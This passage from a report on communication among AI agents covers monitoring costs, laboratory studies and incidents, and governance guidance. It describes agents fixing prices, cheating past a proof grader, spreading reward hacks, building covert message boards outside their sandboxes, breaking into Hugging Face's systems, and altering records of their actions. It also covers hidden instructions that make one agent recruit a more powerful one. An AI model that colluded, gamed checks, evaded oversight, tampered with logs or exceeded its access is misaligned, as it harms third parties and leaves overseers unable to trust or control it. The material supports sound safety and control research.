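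A monitor that reads messages can itself follow an instruction injected into them. DeepSeek V4 Flash was among the models that leaked the most secrets in AE Studio's tests. An operator who uses a model like this for the first stage should give it no tools and let it return only a number, as in a typed message.

### Costs, delay and privacy

The measured overhead of monitoring depends heavily on what the monitor reads. INFA-Guard, whose classifier reads only numerical summaries of messages, increased a team's token use by less than a tenth. Probes need no extra tokens because they read activations the model already produces, but Mohsin and Rahman's raw activations take up about 120 gigabytes for several thousand short discussions. An operator who stores only the probe's scores needs a tiny fraction of that space but can't later apply a better probe to old conversations. In Ghanem's design,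 a CPU can compute four of the five kinds of evidence, and the fifth needs a GPU.

Ghanem chose to check the log afterwards because this doesn't slow the agents down, but the alert may come too late. Checking before delivery makes every message wait for the monitor, and each false alarm stops honest work, so 10,000 false alarms would stop a lot of it. A reasonable compromise is to let messages through and hold back only consequential actions, such as payments or changes to the login system, until the monitor has checked what led to them.

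Audit logs can also leak the private data that auditing is meant to protect. A log of every message in full collects in one place all the card numbers and medical details that agents have passed on. The contracts of Xu and colleagues treat a log like any other destination, so they can bar a message from being logged, which conflicts with an investigator's wish for a complete record. The company can reduce the risk by replacing card numbers with labels before it stores a message, encrypting the rest, recording who opens the log, and deleting old entries once any legal duty to keep them has expired.

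Each of these steps removes something an investigator might need. A clean-up program may change the wording or formatting that carries a hidden signal. If the company deletes entries after 30 days, a pattern that develops over many months will be lost. The supplier may also object to a permanent copy of everything its agent writes. Even if it agrees, the company's log will show what the supplier's agent sent and received, but not what else that agent had read before it replied.

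## Laboratory studies of agents allowed to communicate freely

Operators can judge what is lost by a restriction only if they know what agents do without it. Researchers have therefore given groups of agents forums, private messages and shared files, and recorded how the agents used them.

### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

In August 2026 Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code. Both groups used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

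| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | 102,000 | 310,000 |

The agents with the forum found 12.7 times as many flaws, but they also used 4.2 times as many tokens. They could also search anywhere, whereas Anthropic had told the independent agents to concentrate on each program's core directories. About half of the forum group's flaws lay outside those directories. Dividing 12.7 by 4.2 to adjust for the tokens and by 2 to adjust for the wider search leaves a factor of only about 1.5.

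That remaining gap could be luck. A search that found 21 flaws might plausibly have found anywhere from 13 to 32, and at 32 the two groups would be level. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on the core code. But the calculation slightly understates the forum group's performance, because it counts all 27 million tokens against the core flaws, including those the agents used to search outside the core code.

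In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson argues that many flaws are each contained in a single piece of code, so an agent that reads that piece can find them without help. He expects communication to matter more when agents have to connect their discoveries, for example when one agent finds an unusual kind of flaw and asks another to look for it in its own section. In the software example, the two coders could probably check separate files for mistakes without talking, but the lack of communication would hurt their work more if they had to design the refund feature.

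The forum may still have helped in ways that the token count doesn't measure. Its members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, though they found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite a much larger budget. But Anthropic reports no run in which 45 agents could search anywhere without a forum, so it isn't clear whether the wider search came from the messages or from the freedom to search anywhere, which an operator could allow without letting the agents communicate.

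The risk is that the agents would all look in the same place. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment gave their branch of the program the same name. Even a forum doesn't always prevent this kind of duplication. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of project, although they could have talked to each other first.

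### Tasks where agents depend on each other

Finding bugs is a forgiving task because one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic therefore also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game together for 12 hours, with a forum and a shared store of code. All the games were bad. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they completed few of them because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, mainly because each agent stayed out of the others' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and finished the changes they started. Closing the forum would have done little harm to a team of the older models.

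Discussion can lower a group's accuracy. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of the best model, Mythos 5, did so about 85 percent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The agents either kept their own facts to themselves or gave way once the others seemed to agree. Having every agent list what it knew in a typed form might work better than free discussion, but Anthropic didn't test this.

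Two other experiments show harm caused by a lack of communication. In one, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and they had no way to agree on turns. They sent it requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing.

In the other experiment, three agents had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They took each other for saboteurs and began sabotaging each other in return. Some groups ended the conflict by leaving each other notes in the shared files, in which they explained their orders and asked for a person to decide. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by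 force or did not end. Nobody had set up the files for negotiation, and an operator who had blocked this use of them as a covert channel would have removed the agents' means of reaching a truce.

### Agreeing on prices

Anthropic's pricing game shows the opposite danger. Three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and resold it, each aiming to maximise its own profit. In one version the agents had a private channel, and in the first round one of them warned that a price war would hurt everybody and offered to divide up the market. By round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

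Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, because they could read those prices on a public listings board.

Sellers may not need messages to keep prices high. Suppose 100 buyers per round all choose the cheapest of four sellers. If everyone charges 15, each seller has 25 buyers and earns 25 × 5 = 125 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all 100 buyers and earns 499, but the others see the cut on the board. If they start a price war that drives the price down to about their cost of 10, nobody earns anything after that. Over ten rounds, the price cut brings in 499, while holding the price at 15 brings in 1,250. Each seller can work this out alone, as long as it can see the others' prices and expects them to retaliate.

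Matching prices don't prove collusion, however, because sellers in a price war also end up charging the same amount. Anthropic doesn't report how far above 10 the matched prices were. Other researchers have compared the prices agents reach with the price competition should produce.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated a study by Fish and colleagues with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds and could communicate only through those prices. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.93. Under one version of the instructions, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price. Under another, which told the agents that a lower price can bring in more sales, 29 percent did. The channel was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the wording. Fish and colleagues had found higher prices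 with GPT-4, above the competitive level under both versions. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) extends this work to markets where the products are identical and the cheapest seller makes all the sales, as in the calculation above. Some agents kept prices high even there, depending on how their operators had set them up.

In an auction, by contrast, preventing sellers from messaging each other did help. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers trade metal for 30 rounds, with a competitive price of $90. Sellers who could message each other kept asking for more than $90, while those without messaging stopped doing so after the first 10 rounds. Trade prices differed less, averaging $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the margins of error overlap. These agents ran on GPT-4.1,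 which is much weaker than the models in Anthropic's game. The buyers were also agents that could hold out for a better offer, which may have made high prices harder to sustain.

### What removing a channel achieves

The pricing studies suggest that removing a private channel makes collusion harder in some markets but doesn't reliably prevent it. The operator would also have to hide the prices, but buyers in an open market need to see them. A company that invites bids from several suppliers' agents is in a better position because it can keep each bid secret from the other bidders. Even then, bidders who learn who won each contract could take turns winning.

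Removing the channel also removes evidence. In Anthropic's game, anyone who read the private messages would have found a written agreement on minimum prices. Once the channel was removed, an investigator would have had only a list of equal prices, which could have an innocent explanation. An operator therefore has to decide whether making an agreement harder to reach matters more than being able to read it. If the agents are likely to reach the same prices either way, keeping the channel and reading the messages is better.

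In Garra's experiments, changing what agents gained from high prices worked better than warning them, and neither approach altered their communication channel. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, as a court might for a price-fixing cartel, brought prices close to that level. An additional competitor that entered the market at random lowered them further.

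### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Paglieri, Cross and colleagues published in September 2026, makes a more general case for keeping channels open. The researchers gave 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They told the agents not to cheat and warned them that the grader would detect it if they did.

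The agents could communicate through a public bulletin board, direct messages, and a shared library. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library, where every other agent could study it.

The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Then one of them found a way to get false proofs past the grader. Its accepted proofs went into the library like any others, and agents that were looking for good techniques found the cheat instead. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, lists how the agents divided:

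| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the cheat despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Went on working and never noticed |

So 14 percent cheated and 24 percent objected. Among the 38 agents that noticed, objectors outnumbered cheats by almost two to one.

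Some of the agents that turned to cheating had seen false proofs repeatedly enter the library without penalty and concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. The rules also rewarded speed, because each problem closed permanently once an agent submitted an accepted proof. An honest agent could work on a proof for half an hour and lose the problem to a cheating agent that had spent a fraction of the effort.

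The whistleblowers used the same channels as the agents that cheated. One examined the library, worked out what had happened and told three others by direct message. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it and posted a warning on the public board. Some announced that they would stop work until the organisers restored order, and several proposed fixes for the grader.

### The argument for monitored channels

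Paglieri and colleagues conclude that operators should not respond to such behaviour by cutting agents off. Their main reason, quoted in the Indian Express, is that agents without legitimate channels will set up "unmonitored back-channels". They recommend channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored", so that agents have less reason to build their own and people can see what they write. They also borrow the ideas of penalties that increase with each offence and rules that participants help to make from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries.

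The claim that agents build channels when they have none is based on cases outside the experiment, in which agents set up unapproved message boards. All 100 agents in the experiment had three channels from the start. Neither The Next Web nor Clark mentions a comparison group without channels, so the study can't show whether providing channels makes agents less likely to build others.

The Next Web writes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. This is partly right, since the first agent found the flaw without help and could have kept using it on other problems. But the others found the exploit in the library, and fewer of them would probably have learned of it if the library had been closed. Nobody knows how many of the 34 problems one cheating agent could have claimed alone before the honest agents solved them.

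The experiment also gives little evidence about monitored channels, because nobody monitored them during the run. The agents could send complaints through what they took to be a direct line to the organisers, but the researchers read them only afterwards. The whistleblowers couldn't remove a false proof from the library, dispute a result or penalise anyone. Their complaints and public warnings didn't stop the cheating, which 62 percent of the agents never noticed. Someone reading the complaints would have had less than half an hour to act, so a program that paused the grader after several similar complaints might have been more useful than a person.

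A harder problem is that an official channel may attract mainly agents that want help with their tasks, since an agent that wants to fix prices has good reason to communicate elsewhere. In the DeepMind study, the system put the cheats' work in plain view, and the sellers in Anthropic's game wrote out their agreement on a channel they believed to be private. Finding out where such agents go when they know that somebody is reading would take a different experiment, in which some groups had no channels, some had channels that nobody read, and some had channels with a monitor able to intervene. The researchers would have to count the cheats in each group and search for channels that the agents had built themselves.

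### Agents that know somebody is reading

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents in teams with a chat and gave each agent a programming task that it could not complete honestly, because one of the task's tests was wrong. The researchers instructed the agents not to discuss their tasks and told half of the teams that a human auditor read the chat.

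The researchers expected the auditor to make agents more careful about this rule. Instead, 40 agents in the monitored teams discussed their task in the chat, compared with 20 in the others. Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and some agents addressed them to the team lead. Ozer and colleagues suggest that the agents treated the auditor as someone to report to. The result only modestly supports the idea that monitoring can make a channel more attractive to agents that want to report a problem, because about 94 percent of the monitored agents posted nothing.

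Monitoring did not reliably make agents more willing to report each other. Some teams had a scripted teammate who admitted to cheating, which 31 percent of monitored agents and 29 percent of unmonitored agents mentioned in their final reports. The choice of model mattered far more. Two Claude models reported the teammate in 87 to 97 percent of cases, while the other five models did so in at most 20 percent. All of DeepMind's agents ran on a single model, so a group built on a different model might have produced many more whistleblowers, or hardly any.

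In the auction experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, a monitor read the sellers' messages and, if it found clear collusion, cut all further messages to five characters. The sellers knew they were being watched and could lose their licence. In some sessions, their chief executive also sent them a message threatening to shut them down if their profit margins were too low.

| Condition | Average trade price |
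|---|---|
| No monitor, no threat | $90.52 |
| Monitor | $86.24 |
| Threat from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Monitor and threat | $96.16 |

The monitor lowered prices by about $4 when the sellers were under no particular pressure, but had no visible effect when they were under pressure. Monitoring a channel may therefore achieve very little if the operator also gives agents strong reasons to misuse it.

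Anderson also objects that if developers train agents by rewarding results and penalising misconduct that a monitor detects, the agents may learn to misbehave less visibly or to work together to hide misconduct from the monitor. A monitored channel is most informative when the developer doesn't train the agents that use it on the monitor's verdicts.

### How a cheat spreads, and when a warning stops it

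Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran a controlled comparison, which the accounts of the DeepMind study lack. His agents also faced programming problems with one faulty test, and he instructed them to report such a test and not to cheat. They could open a record of their teammates' work. The table combines results from three of his 17 experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

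| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat, and a warning in the team chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning in the team chat | 82% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that a shared record of finished work can spread cheating, as DeepMind's library appeared to do. The last two suggest why DeepMind's whistleblowers failed. A warning helped a great deal before the system had accepted the cheat but much less afterward, and DeepMind's grader had accepted every false proof before anyone could object. Vaid draws this connection himself.

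Warnings also reduced cheating in larger groups. In networks of 256 agents where no work carried a mark, a single planted cheat led 30 percent of agents to cheat after three further rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, and 12 percent if they posted warnings. Such warnings reduced cheating when they appeared in the chat but had almost no effect as notes in the record of work.

Closing every channel between agents would not have prevented all of this cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who were not told this and had an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated. The results also differed between models, as they did for Ozer and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

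Vaid's results suggest restricting channels selectively rather than opening or closing all of them, because the record of finished work did most of the harm and the chat carried the useful warnings. He recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and that honest agents have a way to get an acceptance reversed. Reversal alone is a weak remedy, since the share of agents that copied the cheat fell only from 96 to 68 percent when a note said that an audit had overturned the acceptance. He did not test whether deleting the cheat from the record would work better.

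In the software team, the two coders could keep their chat while the server kept finished code out of the shared folder until it passed a hidden set of tests. The tester would need the power to suspend a piece of code as soon as it had doubts, and a person or program would have to read its warnings while the coders were still working.

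## Incidents in which agents communicated in unintended ways

In the laboratory studies, researchers decided which channels their agents would have. In the spring and summer of 2026, however, OpenAI's agents wrote to each other inside the company's research network and on a public wiki, using systems that nobody had set up for this purpose. The records of both episodes are unusually detailed.

### Sixty-eight days from the first note to the alarm

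OpenAI trains and tests many agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. In most of these runs, the agents are not supposed to communicate with each other. Some tasks require extra software, so OpenAI connected the sandboxes to a shared internal service that supplied it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this service as a message board. The dates below come from that account and a longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day.

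| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 0 | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | About 14 | One OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | 46 | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the message board but let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | 53–55 | Heavy use by agents causes an outage; OpenAI investigates and rebuilds the service |
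| 8 July | 57 | Agents are exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | 60–62 | Agents break into the systems of Hugging Face |
| 19 July | 68 | Another security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs |

The last alert concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in three days earlier, and OpenAI connected the two on 20 July.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had given the agents a shared login so that they could fetch software, and the same login let them leave notes on the first message board without breaking in. The intended topology had no links between agents, but any agent that found the board could read what any other had left there. Among 1,200 agents, there are 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 possible pairs.

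Rebuilding the service erased the messages and closed some of the routes that agents had used to gain access, but a new board appeared within about two days. Most of the agents on it ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI believes the habit came from training with an official collaboration tool, which taught models that working with other agents is beneficial. In one of this model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A model may therefore look for another channel after an operator clears the first.

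### What the agents used the board for

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the second board. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6 percent used the board.

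The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks found the board while looking for ways to cheat, and stayed on it. Within hours they could produce the answer to any task, but they believed an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer, which did not exist in the form they imagined. OpenAI notes that none of this improved their scores.

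Anyone on the board could write to anyone else, but one agent became a hub, like the planner in the software example, without anyone designing it that way. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments that agents gave each other. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with it.

Messages from other agents also led agents to set aside doubts. One agent had stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Both agents were OpenAI's, whereas prompt injection normally involves an outsider. Objections sometimes worked too. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked for consent, another vetoed the plan and the first dropped it. But more than 90 percent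 of the 533 agents on the board around the height of the attack joined in.

Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so. Many agents in Google DeepMind's study did alert people, but they believed they could contact the organisers directly, whereas one of OpenAI's agents remarked that it had no user to notify. The models and tasks also differed, so the lack of someone to contact may not be the main reason for the different outcomes. DeepMind's advice to give agents official, monitored channels drew partly on cases of this kind.

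### Warnings that nobody connected

One OpenAI team saw evidence of the first message board in late May. On 27 June, responders correctly worked out that agents in a test were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Two weeks later, agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. They treated the outage as a compromised service, removed the exposed login and let the tests resume. The people who had seen the messages and the people who could stop the tests had not combined their information, so a log would not have prevented this.

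A second failure was that OpenAI did not run its existing monitors on these tests. The monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. They already covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so that alert would have come by early on 10 July, at most about a day and a half after the messages resumed. The actual alert came eight days after the breach began.

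This retrospective estimate is probably favourable. OpenAI had already used the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, and it does not report how many false alarms the current system raises. The estimate also covers only when an alarm would have sounded, and an alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

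Wijk and colleagues found that in at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, an agent had altered part of the record of its actions so that it showed a false result or a command the agent had not run. All the alterations they found were small and obvious tests, although they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were trying to deceive a scorer they imagined, and rarely considered deceiving people.

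OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict this, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both statements can be true if OpenAI keeps another record besides the transcripts it gave to the outside researchers, but neither report establishes whether it does. The three researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs.

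Some parts of the record were more reliable. Many agents edited or deleted log files inside their own sandboxes, but this had no effect because OpenAI stored the transcripts elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had changed an earlier entry in those transcripts. Agents also had to prepare an alteration before making it, and the preparation remained visible. This supports keeping logs out of agents' reach, and suggests that the program that reports an agent's actions needs the same protection as the place where the reports are stored.

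Even with good records, the audit was expensive. Over six days, the researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing on AI agents that read the transcripts for them, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The agents made errors that the researchers sometimes didn't notice for a while. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

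The researchers' findings also depended on which records they received. The first 285 or so transcripts from OpenAI covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. The researchers discovered the altered records on their third visit, once they had a nearly complete set. To check that set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for their senders. They found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and a likely sender in another 6. An auditor could run the same test on any log to estimate how much it leaves out.

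### What OpenAI changed

The company's response covers all the weaknesses above, though some of the measures were still in progress when it published the list in August.

| Area | Before the incident | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandboxes shared an internal software service and a login | Virtual machines for risky code, two independent layers of network control, and separate or replaced support services |
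| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and most internal coding | The same monitors on all training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Escalation | On-call staff could judge that a run need not stop | Round-the-clock alerts; staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |

The change to escalation may matter most, because under the new rule staff would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI now intends to include unauthorised coordination between agents among the signs that trigger escalation. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

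Under a rule like this, each false alarm that staff can't resolve in half an hour interrupts research. OpenAI has not yet reported figures on these interruptions.

As part of its overall response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and alignment work, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't say how much money or how many weeks. The pause was also used to prepare for a more capable model, so the delay wasn't due only to separating agents.

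OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from unverified sources and to stop when a task is impossible. If this works, agents would try to use hidden channels less often, which better sandboxes can't achieve.

### The wiki

On 4 September 2026, four independent researchers published evidence of another message board in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026). They reconstructed around 18,000 posts, nearly all on a German wiki for software developers that people had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. They think the agents that wrote the posts were distinct from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

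The agents had to answer a series of timed questions, usually five, by looking up statistics on the web. They were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them. Many agents received the same questions at different times, so an agent on its fourth question could post its questions and answers, and an agent still on its second could use them to prepare. This makes the test results an unreliable measure of what each agent could do alone.

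In the timeline given by Willison, who had earlier proposed the quarantined agent, agents began posting lists of links on the wiki on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed and removed them on 2 June. On 16 June the agents began cooperating on a large scale and made about 13,000 edits within a week. Some noticed that the moderator was deleting pages and made backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June and resumed briefly in early July.

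The researchers recovered most deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, but a few are lost because the wiki didn't keep very short edits. They attributed the posts to OpenAI because many agents had put the company's name in their usernames, 98.5 percent of the edits came from a cloud provider that OpenAI uses, and OpenAI's tool for reading web pages usually visited the same pages within minutes. They could not see the agents' reasoning and don't know whether the task was part of training or a test.

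The visitor records also suggest that OpenAI employees first looked at the wiki on 21 June, almost three weeks after the moderator noticed the posts. If so, somebody at the company already knew that agents were using a website as a message board when, six days later, the on-call staff let a run with an internal message board continue. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two groups had talked.

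OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face incident in August didn't explicitly mention the wiki. The day after the researchers published their findings, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether this proved that requirements for AI companies had to be mandatory.

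### How far copying explains the pattern

The agents soon had popular meeting pages, fashions in usernames and a common vocabulary. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) shows that most of this pattern comes from copying, a much simpler process than the group organisation it resembles. The study covered 1,201 usernames used to write on pages about the test questions, and examined how each newcomer chose a page, a name and its wording.

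In all three cases, agents picked an option about as often as it appeared in what they could see. The wiki listed recent edits, for example, and a page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits attracted about a fifth of the newcomers' choices. De Marzo and colleagues built a simulation in which each agent has a 26 percent chance of creating a page and otherwise picks one at random from the last 100 edits, regardless of how useful it is. In the simulation, 8.4 percent of pages attracted at least ten writers, compared with 9.7 percent on the real wiki.

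For wording, the probability that an agent uses form A when it could also use form B is

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) · ρ

where ρ is the share of A among the uses already on the page. The terms μ_A and μ_B are the chances that an agent writes A or B out of its own habit, even if it has seen only the other. For example, agents called the fourth question either "R4" or "#4". With habits of 0.05 and 0.04, which are close to the measured values for such invented labels, a page on which 80 percent of the labels are "R4" leads the next agent to write "R4" with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8 = 0.78. Habits were stronger for things like capital letters, which models use in their own way wherever they write.

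When agents' habits are weak, whoever writes first largely decides what later agents write. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that an outsider could steer such a group by posting early on a page its agents will read, without access to the models or their instructions. The moderator deleted pages a median of 15 days after they were created, while a typical username was active for two hours, so one post could reach many generations of agents. Nobody has planted a post to test this conclusion, and a false answer may be harder to spread than a label.

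Agents may also have behaved similarly for reasons other than copying. Agents on the same page often had the same task, and some named themselves after it, so they might have chosen similar names without seeing each other's. This is a weaker explanation for arbitrary choices such as "R4" or "#4". The wiki recorded what was available to read, but not what agents read. The model explains where agents gathered and how they wrote, but not why they decided to share answers. Even so, a monitor that treated shared names and vocabulary as proof of a plan would often be wrong.

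### Contact switched on by default

Default settings can also put agents in contact. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests, and customers can build agents on its platform. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni reported that the platform by default placed new agents in the same team and let them find each other. In another example of the confused deputy problem, instructions hidden in a record led a harmless agent in his tests to recruit a more powerful one. The second agent then carried out actions that the author of the instructions had no permission to perform.

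ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Its position is defensible because agents that can't find each other can't divide up work. But a customer who had never asked for cooperation probably wouldn't have known that these links existed. Costello recommended requiring a person's approval for powerful actions and splitting agents into teams by duty. Splitting twenty agents into four teams of five reduces the number of pairs that share a team from 190 to 40. Costello demonstrated the weakness but did not report that anyone had used it in a real attack.

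### How often does separation hold?

These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often attempts to keep agents separate fail. The two best-documented cases come from the same company and the same summer, and the agents involved may have learned to communicate this way from similar training.

The Hugging Face incident also took place under reduced safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. If each agent acted independently, a hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into 7. But the agents influenced each other through the message board, where one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

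Outsiders learned about the wiki only because it kept its old pages. Volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation. In mid-September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six more reports of unexpected behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes two in which agents shared information through a software repository or a public file host. OpenAI warned that the reports are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

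The number of runs in which separation worked is missing, so the failure rate is unknown. One failure in 100 isolated runs would be alarming, while one in 10 million might be tolerable, depending on the harm. OpenAI has reviewed millions of past runs for signs of misbehaviour, so it may be able to calculate this rate for its own agents. Its published charts show how unauthorised communication changed during a single training run, but not how often isolated agents stayed isolated.

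## What official guidance and security reviews recommend

Nobody knows how often attempts to keep agents apart fail, so guidance writers have to work without that figure. One of the most detailed pieces of guidance is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote with funding from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It describes a range of controls and leaves operators to choose among them according to the possible harm. The framework has no legal force, and its publication doesn't commit the government to any action.

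### Sorting systems by who can enforce a rule

The framework sorts deployments into three tiers by how far any two interacting agents are under common control. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as the company does with its planner, coders and tester. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or take from a platform such as an online marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar parties under no common authority.

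The supplier's agent puts the refund project in the federated tier if a contract covers how the agents deal with each other, and in the open tier if not. A company can easily misjudge its tier. For example, if a customer sends an agent to a help desk built for people, the system now includes an agent the company doesn't control.

Within each tier, Reid and colleagues trace how a condition such as free-form messaging leads to a failure and then to harm. Prevention controls act before the failure, and recovery controls limit the damage afterwards. Foundational controls, such as logs and agent identities, do little alone but make other controls possible. Assurance activities test whether the other controls work.

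A year earlier, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, assumed that one organisation configured and deployed every agent. They described six ways such a system can fail, including errors that spread between agents and false agreement among similar models. They focused on finding and analysing these failures, mainly through staged testing, and left each organisation to decide on remedies. They also paid more attention to unreliable agents than to deceptive ones, because they thought most organisations' problems came from agents' lack of capability. The 2026 framework adds price-fixing, deceptive bargaining and hidden codes, largely because it also covers agents with different owners, which have more reason to deceive each other.

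### Advice on messages

Typed messages, which the framework calls structured handoffs, are among its most strongly recommended controls. In one example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes on a plain-text request that doesn't mention the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a typed message, the empty airport field would have made the agent ask for the airport before booking.

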